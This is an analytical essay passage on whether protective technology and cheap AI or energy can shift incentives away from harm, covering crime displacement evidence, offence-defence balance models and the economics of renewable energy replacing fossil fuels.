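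Later reviews have similar findings but do not remove these doubts. In *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) used meta-analysis, whereas earlier reviews had mostly relied on what the original researchers reported. They describe displacement as rarely total. However, the research organisation 3ie rates confidence in the review as low in its evidence database, and the review covers policing in particular places, which is only partly the same subject. Farrell cites a 2015 review of immobilisers in which 15 of 16 studies found a reduction in theft. Some found displacement to unprotected cars, but the overall fall in theft outweighed it.

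Diffusion happens because offenders often can't tell exactly which targets have protection. The last Dutch cars built without immobilisers looked much like the first ones built with them, and were stolen less often than other unprotected cars. In *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, Van Ours and Vollaard studied a Dutch rule requiring burglary-proof doors and windows in all homes built from 1999. The annual burglary rate in new homes fell by 26 percent, from 1.1 to 0.8 percent, and burglars also seemed to avoid older homes right beside them.

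Partial displacement still leaves a gain. Suppose a measure prevents N crimes at the protected targets, a share d of them reappears elsewhere, and each one that reappears does s times as much harm as the original. The net gain, measured in original crimes, is

N(1 − ds)

In the Dutch working paper, d is about 0.36 (26 divided by 72). If a stolen old car counts the same as a stolen new one, s is 1, and the country keeps 64 percent of the benefit. When people switch to something less deadly, s is below 1, and there is a gain even if everyone switches. But the measure makes things worse if s is greater than 1/d, which here means a substitute more than about 2.8 times as harmful as the original. Dutch thieves could have turned to carjacking, for example, but van Ours and Vollaard report that it stayed very rare.

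Displacement also depends on how many cars are protected. Suppose thieves would otherwise steal 100 cars, spread evenly across all the cars on the road. If half the cars have immobilisers, the working paper's estimates imply 14 thefts from the protected half and 63 from the other half, or 77 in total. If every car has one, the total falls to 28. Farrell similarly criticises the Dutch study for measuring displacement while there were still plenty of old cars to steal.

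### Do these results apply to determined attackers?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns large numbers of people acting on impulse or looking for an easy gain. Even among car thieves, the more professional ones were harder to stop. Farrell and Brown (2015) cite signs that better security reduced joyriding faster and more than theft for resale, and that it disproportionately deterred adolescents. A state or a terrorist group is likely to behave more like the professionals, but with more money and much more patience. Being delayed may also matter less to them, because a weapons programme can survive years of delay, whereas a suicidal crisis may pass in hours.

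Counting successes is also misleading when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose a group has a 50 percent chance of success each time it tries, and a new safeguard cuts that chance by 72 percent, to 14 percent. Over ten independent attempts, the expected number of successes falls from 5 to 1.4. That would be an excellent result for car theft, but the chance of at least one success is still about 78 percent.

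The displacement figures are an especially poor guide to catastrophic actions, because results from 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects can't predict what one well-funded organisation will do when it meets an obstacle. Its substitute could also be far worse than its first choice, which would make s large. If it gives up on explosives and turns to a contagious pathogen, the obstacle may have done more harm than good.

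The analytical method is also harder to apply to catastrophic actions. Analysts can reconstruct the script of a car theft from thousands of examples, but they have no engineered pandemic to study and would have to guess at many of the steps. Terrorism is a partial exception because some types of attack have happened often. *Editorial introduction to 'Opportunity makes the thief. Really?'* argues that many more aircraft would explode if it were easy to take a bomb on board. This is very plausible, but the editorial offers it as an illustration and does not measure what attackers did instead of bombing aircraft.

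Some of the findings don't depend on the attacker's state of mind. Britain changed the gas for everyone, so it never had to identify the people at risk, and the European Union regulated a limited number of carmakers instead of appealing to millions of drivers. Replacing ozone-depleting chemicals also relied on changing what industry supplied. If a dangerous capability requires an input that only a few suppliers can provide, controlling those suppliers can stop even a determined attacker. Coverage has to be much more complete than it was for cars, because protecting half of the cars reduced theft, but a terrorist group may need only one careless supplier.

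Deterring casual offenders is still useful when the attackers who matter most are determined. It leaves the police fewer attempts to investigate and may stop some people who would have succeeded by luck. But as the previous section showed, having fewer attackers helps most where other safeguards already make most attempts fail.

The arms race over immobilisers is probably the closest guide to a contest with a capable adversary. Immobilisers held off most thieves for about a decade, which gave manufacturers time to design better ones. A state might defeat a comparable safeguard much faster, and it could keep its method secret until it needed to use it. Defenders would then have to find the weakness themselves, without a warning like a rise in thefts.

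## What could advanced AI add, and does it help attackers as much?

Finding your own weaknesses before an attacker does takes a lot of skilled labour, such as reading code, testing locks or working out how a new virus might spread. Few organisations can pay for enough of it. Advanced AI could make this work cheap, so that researchers invent protective technologies sooner and defenders can afford protection that is too expensive today, such as checking every line of a hospital's software instead of a sample. It could also change the order in which technologies arrive, so that, for example, a vaccine exists before the weapon it protects against.

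Attackers can use the same labour, though. In the decision rule from the first section, cheap research lowers an attacker's costs, C, and raises the chance of success, p, while better defences do the opposite. Which effect is larger may vary by weapon.

### Which technology arrives first

Smallpox reached the Americas on European ships long before anyone had a vaccine. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He argues that developing vaccines first would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

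In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed trying to influence this kind of ordering through a policy he called differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His reason was that bans are imperfect, which may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying weapons could be fatal.

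Sandberg describes three kinds of technology that are worth speeding up. A safety technology, such as a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, modifies the dangerous technology. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology. A substitute, such as the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying ones, offers the same benefit with less risk. These correspond roughly to blocking an act, defeating its effect and improving the alternative.

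Speeding up protection also takes less agreement than banning a danger. If a ban needs twenty countries to comply and each has a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all twenty do is only 36 percent. If a protective project needs just one of twenty funders and each has a 10 percent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) says that the policy requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to be able to change its timing. It finds that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg gives examples of anticipation going badly wrong. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth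 bomber. Encryption is an easier case. Cryptographers know that a full-scale quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, so they are developing replacements before anyone has built one.

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate good technology from bad. In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he wrote that the parts of technology are so intertwined that suppressing one would end all technological progress. He thought attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps half a decade. His argument is stronger against suppressing technology than against speeding up protection. If AI cut the time needed to develop a defence from ten years to four, five years of secrecy would be long enough to develop it.

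### Which AI tools to speed up

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the researchers Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, applies this idea to AI itself. (Forethought is a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.) They recommend speeding up three kinds of application:

- **Epistemic tools** help people see what is coming, for example by forecasting new technologies or checking facts.
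- **Coordination tools** help groups reach agreements and keep them. An AI arms inspector, for instance, could check that a country is honouring a treaty without leaking its other secrets.
- **Risk-targeted tools** address one particular danger, such as software that watches for early signs of a pandemic.

Many of the risk-targeted tools are structural interventions, as is the AI inspector, which raises the chance that cheating is punished. Epistemic tools could help with what Bostrom calls Type 0 accidents, which happen because well-meaning experimenters underestimate a risk, although these tools don't change what people want or what they can do. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power.

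They suggest four ways to make a chosen application arrive sooner. Developers can collect specialised training data and build tests that score performance, since AI improves fastest at measurable tasks. They can write software around an existing model to make it better at the task, even if the next model makes that software obsolete. Companies and governments can reserve computing power for protective research. They can also work on obstacles unrelated to AI, perhaps by designing a better interface or preparing institutions to adopt the tool.

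Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect gains of weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, and possibly years for neglected ones. Even small gains could be important. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in month 30 and the protection against it in month 32. Speeding up the protection by three months would make it available one month before the capability instead of two months after. But if hospitals then take a year to install it, they are still exposed for eleven months.

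Work on protective AI may also speed up AI in general, including the dangerous kinds. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that automating research in one field could make it easier to automate research in another, and treats this as a drawback to weigh against the benefit. The drawback is probably small for something like a negotiation tool and larger for a system that does research. The appendices also relate the proposal to d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's programme for accelerating defensive technologies that need no central controller.

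### Can a large enough budget cover every threat?

In *AI Safety Paradox*, the AI entrepreneur Richard Socher argues that cheap intelligence will favour defenders. He supposes that a defender has a budget B and that protecting against one threat costs c, so the budget covers B/c threats. If the list of possible threats is long but finite, the defender can eventually afford to cover them all as c falls towards zero. This is his reply to the common claim that defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to be right every time, while an attacker has to be right only once.

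The argument is valid if c falls below B/N, where N is the number of threats. But each of its premises is open to question.

**The list may be too long.** Socher estimates that about 40,000 viruses could viably attack the human body, but his source is an AI agent's answer, which is weak evidence. A finite list can also keep growing, because programmers introduce new software flaws every day. In Socher's favour, one defence can sometimes cover many threats. Sandberg mentions universal vaccines, which would protect against a whole class of pathogens.

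**Attackers may gain more.** Socher assumes that defenders have the larger budget, and concedes that his argument fails if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders cannot. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that large American technology firms with early access to a powerful AI model disclosed more flaws, with no sign that attackers exploited the extra ones. But *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI makes it worthwhile to attack obscure systems that used to take too much effort.

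**Deployment may stay expensive.** Designing a vaccine is mostly thinking, but somebody also has to test it, manufacture it and put it into people's arms. If thinking makes up a share s of the cost and becomes free, the total cost falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Suppose thinking makes up 60 percent of the cost of a defence and 90 percent of the cost of an attack. If AI made that thinking free, the defence would cost 2.5 times less and the attack ten times less. These shares are illustrative, and the real ones will vary by threat. But an attacker can often skip the expensive steps. A terrorist, for example, does not need to run a clinical trial or supply a whole population.

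Suppose a defender has 100,000 to spend and each threat costs 100 to cover, while an attacker has 1,000 to spend and each attempt costs 10. Making thinking free cuts these costs to 40 per threat and 1 per attempt. The defender can now cover 2,500 threats instead of 1,000, and the attacker can make 1,000 attempts instead of 100. In the table, attackers are assumed to choose their methods at random, because they can't tell which ones the defender has covered, and an attempt is assumed to succeed whenever the defender hasn't covered the method.

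| Threats on the list | Coverage before | Successful attacks before | Coverage after | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 40% | 60 | 100% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 90 | 25% | 750 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 99 | 2.5% | 975 |

When thinking takes little effort, attacks stop in the first row and become much more frequent in the other two. With these numbers, the defender is better off only if the new coverage is above about 94 percent. Socher may therefore be right about the final state but wrong about the years before it, when defenders could cover more threats than ever and still suffer more attacks.

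His final state also requires the remaining cost of 40 to fall. To cover 10,000 threats with the same budget, the defender would have to cut the total cost per threat to 10. AI would have to make manufacturing, testing and installation cheap, as well as research. Capable robots might eventually do this, but the argument then depends on a much larger change than cheap intelligence.

### What happens when both sides invest more?

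The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If an army needs $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. The ratio can change as the sums grow, so defeating a $2 million defence may not take $6 million. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders can walk around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border more than doubles its value.

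Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this effect for ground invasions and for attacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In the software model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

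A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws, and the attacker and defender always put in equal effort. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides find different flaws, but later helps the defender, because there are few flaws left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

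They list four conditions that together produce the pattern:

1. Full coverage of any one point stops an attack there.
2. The defender can reach full coverage of every point by investing enough.
3. At lower levels of investment, gaps remain for the attacker to exploit.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but gets somewhere if it succeeds at even one point.

Socher's argument relies mainly on the second condition, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it holds for missile defence. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, and every missile that gets through strikes the ship. Ten missiles produce one strike on average and a thousand produce a hundred, even though the ship fires a hundred times as many interceptors. To saturate the sky around it, the ship would need so many interceptors that they would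 probably get in each other's way. Saturation is more plausible for defensive drones, because they can hover and coordinate. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

In the model, better tools for finding flaws count as more effort by both sides, which would help attackers first and defenders later. But Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case where both sides run identical tools, the attacker finds nothing the defender has missed. They conclude that the short-term effect is ambiguous. In the long run, defenders would win decisively if they could find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

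The main simplification is that the defender benefits as soon as it finds a flaw. In practice, attackers can still use the flaw until users install the repair.

### Does the balance move, and is there only one?

Past technological revolutions give some reason to doubt that AI will upset the balance between attack and defence. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, but hacking has neither disappeared nor become catastrophic. Reading a human genome has also become vastly cheaper, without an obvious rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war per head of population have swung widely since 1400 but show no clear long-run trend. This is possibly because everyone who attacks also has to defend. An invader must hold the conquered land, and a hacker must protect his own computers, so a technology that makes attack or defence easier may not favour either side overall.

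This record is less reassuring about individuals than about states. Death rates in war also depend on alliances, politics and medicine, so they are a poor measure of how easy it is to attack. Some technologies clearly did help attackers or defenders in particular kinds of fighting. Cannon made castle walls much less useful, and machine guns and barbed wire made it much harder to advance across open ground. Rapid-fire weapons also increased the number of people a single gunman could kill, which is closer to Bostrom's concern than the outcome of wars between armies. If scaling has a turning point, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, we can't tell from a long period of stability how far away that point is.

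There may also be no single balance between offence and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so a change that favours the defender in one contest can favour the attacker in another. For example, a country that vaccinates its whole population against a dangerous pathogen is much safer from terrorists who might release it. But its government could also release the pathogen abroad with less fear of infecting its own people, so this defensive measure may leave neighbouring countries in more danger than before.

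Another problem with having many balances is that an attacker may need to win in only one domain. If a pathogen alone could destroy civilization, perfect computer security would not prevent it. Suppose there are five such domains and each defence independently has a 95 percent chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is only 77 percent. If AI greatly strengthened four of the defences, the fifth would be no stronger, and attackers might switch to that domain.

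Within a single domain, however, the defender can have the advantage, because an attack usually takes several steps and the defender needs to stop only one. If an attack requires four independent steps and each has a 50 percent chance of working, the whole attack succeeds about 6 percent of the time. But the defender needs a strong defence against at least one step in every domain, because an attacker can choose the weakest domain. This is a good reason to direct additional effort to the domain with the weakest defences, even if AI would make faster progress in another.

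The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, does not predict whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more. Its chapter on cyberattacks calls the balance "critical but dynamic" and says that it depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. It says defenders are at a disadvantage because there is no standard way to assure the quality of AI tools. Hospitals and power companies are therefore slow to trust them, while a criminal can use an unreliable tool and try again if it fails. Attackers can also run freely downloadable models on their own machines, where no company can detect the misuse.

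### What is already faster, and what still has to wait

AI has already sped up work that happens entirely on computers. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and the tasks have become much longer since. Software researchers can test an idea in seconds and send the result to users over the internet. The firms that Mosk studied more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But these were some of the world's richest technology companies, so their results show what AI can do for defenders who already have the staff to use it.

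Biology moves more slowly because ideas have to work in the physical world. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI can generate new protein designs, but these often don't function as intended, so scientists have to test them. Research still speeds up overall, because testing a batch of AI designs takes much less time than creating designs by hand. AI agents are also starting to automate the cycle of design and testing.

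How much time faster design saves depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a vaccine takes two months to design, ten to test and twelve to manufacture and distribute. Instant design would cut the total only from 24 months to 22. AI could save more by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail, or by helping to run the tests and the factory. A stockpile would remove most of the wait, but only for a threat someone had foreseen.

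Factories also improve partly through practice. Sandberg notes that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent each time cumulative production has doubled. At that rate, cumulative production must grow more than eightfold to halve the price. Better designs might speed this up, but someone still has to build the plants and produce the modules.

Adoption may be the slowest stage, because it depends on people who may not want the technology or can't afford it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes organisations that face attackers strengthened by AI but have too little money, and computer systems too old, to adopt AI defences. Even rich institutions can resist new technology. The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed the locks for many years, and that officers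 may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

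## Can cheap energy make dangerous choices unprofitable?

Power companies burn coal to sell electricity, and most would willingly sell solar electricity instead if it cost them less. This makes climate damage the clearest case for removing the relative gain from a harmful choice. Bostrom, who classes this kind of problem as a Type 2b vulnerability, assumes that few people would do such slight damage if they gained nothing from it. Cheap clean energy could remove that gain.

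### Why solar power and batteries became cheap

After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) explains that mining and drilling have improved, but companies have had to move on to deposits that are harder to reach. Solar power, wind power and batteries, however, have become roughly 10 percent cheaper each year for several decades.

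Economists call this pattern a learning curve, or Wright's law, after the engineer Theodore Wright, who described it in aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s. It relates the cost of a product to the total amount that manufacturers have ever made:

c = c₀ × (x / x₀)^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and w determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same proportion, 1 − 2^(−w), called the learning rate. If w is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent, so a product that costs 100 will cost 80 after one doubling, 64 after two and about 51 after three.

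*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives the latest worldwide figures for renewable electricity costs. In these figures, the cost of building and running a plant is spread over all the electricity it generates.

| Technology | Cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity | $44 per megawatt-hour | −89% |
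| Onshore wind electricity | $33 per megawatt-hour | −71% |
| Large four-hour battery, installed | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | about −95% |

The learning rates are much less certain than the costs. Dardour and colleagues estimate 34 percent for solar installations worldwide, but their regional estimates range from 15 percent in Brazil to 49 percent in Europe. Some of the recent fall in prices also came from shrinking profits rather than learning, so it could reverse. Solar module prices dropped by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had expanded so much that they were selling at close to cost. According to pv magazine, a comparison of 40 studies and 150 scenarios found none that predicted this drop. Overcapacity also helped to cut the price of battery packs for stationary storage by 45 percent in 2025, to $70 per kilowatt-hour, according to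 BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025).

Solar electricity cost the same in 2025 as in 2024, and Dardour and colleagues expect slower progress from now on. The formula predicts some slowing too. The world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, including 511 added that year. At that pace, the next doubling will take nearly five years, and the one after that more than nine.

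Wright's law also does not explain why costs fall. Way and colleagues point out that production may not cause the savings directly, since it tends to rise along with research and general effort. If most of the savings come from research, AI could lower costs without waiting for more factories, but if most come from practice on the factory floor, the factories have to come first.

### The 2022 forecast and what has happened since

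Energy models used to greatly underestimate how fast solar power would get cheaper. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell 15 percent a year, which adds up to an 80 percent reduction over ten years, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate.

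Their own method adds a random error to Wright's law, which gives a range of likely costs. Earlier researchers had tested it on 50 technologies by making forecasts from the data available at past dates and comparing them with what happened. Across about 6,000 forecasts, the actual errors closely matched those the method predicted.

Way and colleagues then compared a world that replaces fossil fuels by around 2050 with one that keeps relying on them. They estimated about an 80 percent chance that the fast transition would be cheaper, before counting any climate damage. The expected saving was about $12 trillion with future costs discounted at 1.4 percent a year, or about $5 trillion at 5 percent. In 2050, electricity grids would cost more under the fast transition ($670 billion versus $530 billion), but the whole energy system would cost less ($5.9 trillion versus $6.3 trillion).

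Costs have since moved broadly as Way and colleagues expected. Dardour and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant would have. But Way and colleagues forecast what costs would be if the world built enough clean energy, and did not predict that it would.

Emissions have been slower to respond, and those from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that researchers at the Global Carbon Budget, an annual count of emissions, expect a fall of 0.4 percent in 2026, the first since 2020. Part of the fall comes from the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which made oil expensive, and the researchers think emissions will probably rebound when the oil shock ends. Solar power,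 wind power and electric vehicles met two thirds of the *growth* in energy demand, so they have not yet begun to replace fossil fuels worldwide. Infobae's *Las renovables y la guerra de Irán impulsan una caída* (2026) reports that the same researchers expect emissions to fall 0.9 percent in China but rise 4.4 percent in India.

### Why old coal plants keep running

Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $80 per megawatt-hour, including construction. The owner of an old plant has already paid for construction, so keeping it running costs only $35. Reliable clean supply costs $60. A company deciding what to build will make $20 more per megawatt-hour by choosing clean power, whatever the electricity sells for. But replacing the old plant with clean power would cost its owner $25 more per megawatt-hour than keeping it running.

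| Price of reliable clean supply | New coal plant at $80 | Old coal plant at $35 |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | Worth building | Worth running |
| $60 | Not worth building | Worth running |
| $34 | Not worth building | Not worth running |

Clean power therefore has to become 42 percent cheaper before price alone closes the old plant. At a learning rate of 20 percent, cumulative production would have to grow more than fivefold. A carbon tax would close the plant sooner. Burning coal releases very roughly one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a tax of a little over $25 a tonne would make the old plant unprofitable at today's $60.

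Waiting for old plants to wear out is slow. Way and colleagues estimate that owners replace 2 to 4 percent of energy infrastructure each year. If owners retire 3 percent of the original coal plants each year and build no more, 40 percent remain after twenty years.

Prices in good locations have already passed the first threshold. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) gives a cost of $54 to $82 per MWh for round-the-clock solar power with batteries in very sunny regions, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal power in China and more than $100 for new gas power worldwide. "Round-the-clock" here means 95 percent reliability, so another source has to cover the rest, and old coal or gas plants might keep running to do so.

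The second threshold may also be closer than the example suggests. Woodwell Climate's *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power* uses estimates in which power from a new coal plant costs 67 percent more than power from one that is fully paid off. If power from the new plant costs $80, power from the old one costs $48. Dardour and colleagues report that wind farms with batteries already cost less than *running* existing coal and gas plants in several large economies, including China, Germany and the United Kingdom. But coal still supplies nearly half of China's electricity. A battery that lasts a few hours does not replace a coal plant during a windless week, even if the wind farm is cheaper over the year.

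### What cheaper energy does to demand and to oil producers

When energy becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. A household with cheap electricity might heat more rooms or buy a second car. Way and colleagues call this a "good problem" because the extra energy would be clean and would improve people's lives. They also tested faster and slower growth in energy use and found that their conclusions held. Their argument is good if the extra supply is clean, but it is weaker while coal and gas still meet part of the growth in demand, because a rebound can then keep old coal and gas plants running.

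Owners of oil and gas may cause a different problem. If they expect clean energy to lower future prices, they have a reason to sell sooner. Suppose it costs $20 to extract a barrel of oil that sells for $60 today, so the owner makes $40. If she expects a price of $90 in ten years, the later profit of $70 is worth about $43 today at an interest rate of 5 percent, so she waits. If she expects clean energy to lower the price to $50, the later profit of $30 is worth only about $18 today, so she sells now.

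Selling oil early could raise emissions in the short run, but not every barrel sold early adds to the total.

Low prices also make expensive deposits not worth developing, so some oil stays in the ground permanently. Way and colleagues think competition could push fossil-fuel prices down, but only at much lower production, with just the cheapest producers left. States might also have less reason to fight over oil if it were less valuable.

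### Did substitutes or law save the ozone layer?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Spray cans were easy to change because other propellants were cheap, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Refrigerators were harder to change. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it a few years later, when regulation looked likely.

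The Montreal Protocol at first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a near-total ban. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes.

Law probably mattered more than substitutes at the start. Many substitutes cost more than CFCs, so companies had little reason to finish developing them unless they expected a ban. But the prospect of substitutes made the ban much easier to accept, because governments could sign without asking anyone to give up refrigeration, and DuPont could expect to sell the replacements.

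Law also remained necessary wherever the banned product was still cheaper. After 2012, factories in eastern China made a banned CFC for use in foam. Scientists detected the emissions in the atmosphere, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities tightened enforcement. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

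Unlike the CFC substitutes, clean electricity is already cheaper than electricity from new fossil-fuel plants in most places. Subsidies helped create the early market. But only a few companies made CFCs, whereas almost every household and business uses fossil fuels. Way and colleagues accept that governments will still need policies against fossil fuels to remove them completely. In the coal example, those policies would have to deal with the plants that cost $35 to run.

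### Where cheap electricity is not a substitute

Electric cars show how quickly a substitute can become competitive. According to BloombergNEF, they now cost no more than petrol cars in almost every class in China. They still cost more than petrol cars in North America and Europe, partly because batteries there are 44 to 56 percent more expensive than in China.

Long-distance aircraft, ships and some industrial processes are harder to run on batteries. For these, the fast transition in Way and colleagues' model uses electricity to make hydrogen, and sometimes turns the hydrogen into other fuels such as ammonia. They concede that gas might be cheaper for some of these uses, in which case price alone would not remove the emissions. Making cement also releases carbon dioxide from limestone, so clean power would remove only part of its emissions.

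Cheap electricity also does little to reduce emissions from clearing forests. The Global Carbon Budget figures in Gulf News put total carbon dioxide emissions in 2026 at 43.3 billion tonnes, with 38.2 billion from fossil fuels. The remaining 5.1 billion come from changes in land use, and these emissions are rising.

Cheap energy could also help remove carbon dioxide from the air, which would undo some of the effect of past emissions. But removal earns money only if someone pays for it, so it needs a subsidy or a legal duty even if the energy is almost free. The researcher Julia Pongratz, quoted in Infobae, says new removal techniques are still very limited. The world can emit only about 150 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide before it exceeds 1.5 degrees of warming, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

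### What AI has contributed so far

Larger factories, accumulated experience and fierce competition explain most of the fall in clean energy costs since 2010, so AI cannot account for much of it. The clearest results from deployed AI are in running existing equipment. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) reports that AI tools improve the performance of power equipment and help grids respond to changes in supply and demand.

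Google reported in 2016 that AI had cut the energy used for cooling in its data centres by up to 40 percent, and in 2019 that forecasting wind output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of its wind power by roughly 20 percent. Both figures are the company's own, and the second uses a weak baseline of no advance commitments to the grid.

Work on new materials is mostly still in the laboratory. In 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions of 2.2 million crystal structures and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. Some might be useful in batteries or solar cells, but a stable crystal can still be hard to make or have no useful properties. Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made dozens of predicted compounds in less than three weeks. Other chemists re-examined the results and disputed that any of the materials were new.

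Researchers have used AI to control experimental fusion machines. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and a tokamak uses a magnetic field to hold the hot gas, or plasma, in which this happens. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained an AI controller in a simulator, then used it to hold plasma in several different shapes in a tokamak in Lausanne. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI to predict a type of plasma instability about 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it. Better control removes one obstacle to fusion power, but engineers still have to build a plant that produces electricity at a competitive price. The first plants would be expensive because builders would have little experience to draw on, and they would have to compete with solar power at $44 per megawatt-hour.

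Many delays and costs would also remain if equipment became cheaper. Solar electricity costs $36 per megawatt-hour in China but $62 in the United States and $65 in Germany. Dardour and colleagues blame slow permits, bottlenecks in grid connections and higher costs for the parts of a project other than the panels. AI can help developers write permit applications, but officials still have to approve them and workers still have to build the power lines. If applications take almost no effort to write, the queue could get longer.

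Borrowing costs can matter as much as the technology. Installed solar systems became about 6 percent cheaper in 2025, but their electricity did not, mainly because capital became more expensive. A typical system costs $667 per kilowatt and generates about 1.4 megawatt-hours a year for each kilowatt. Repaying that cost over 25 years takes about $27 per megawatt-hour at 3 percent interest and $52 at 10 percent. AI would have to nearly halve the cost of the whole system to offset the higher interest rate. Real financing costs range from around 3 percent in the safest markets to above 10 percent in the riskiest (Dardour et al.), and much of the growth in demand will come from poorer countries where borrowing is expensive.

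### The electricity that AI uses

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3 percent of the total. AI is the main reason for the growth, though not all of this electricity is for AI.

Worldwide, clean energy could cover the increase in data centres' electricity use. At the average output that Dardour and colleagues report, the solar capacity added in 2025 alone should generate about 700 terawatt-hours a year, compared with a projected increase of 530. But solar power used by data centres can't also replace coal. Data centres also need electricity at night and in particular places, where the grid may have little clean power to spare.

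Data centres make new gas plants less attractive but may keep old coal plants open longer. Their demand for power contributed to a shortage of gas turbines that roughly doubled the cost of building a new gas plant. Buyers now wait five to seven years for many turbines, while developers can usually complete a solar or wind project with batteries in one or two years once they have permits and a grid connection. If rising demand also pushes up the price of electricity, however, old coal plants earn more and their owners have less reason to close them.

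AI could still reduce emissions overall if it saved enough energy elsewhere. If data centres used 3 percent of the world's electricity, AI would have to cut everyone else's use by about 3 percent to offset that. Better control of buildings and grids might achieve this, but the results so far are too narrow to show that it will.

### When cheaper technology makes harm easier

Cheaper energy technology can also lower the cost of building a nuclear weapon. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction than natural uranium does. Weapons need uranium enriched to a much higher level, but a state can use similar technology to make both.

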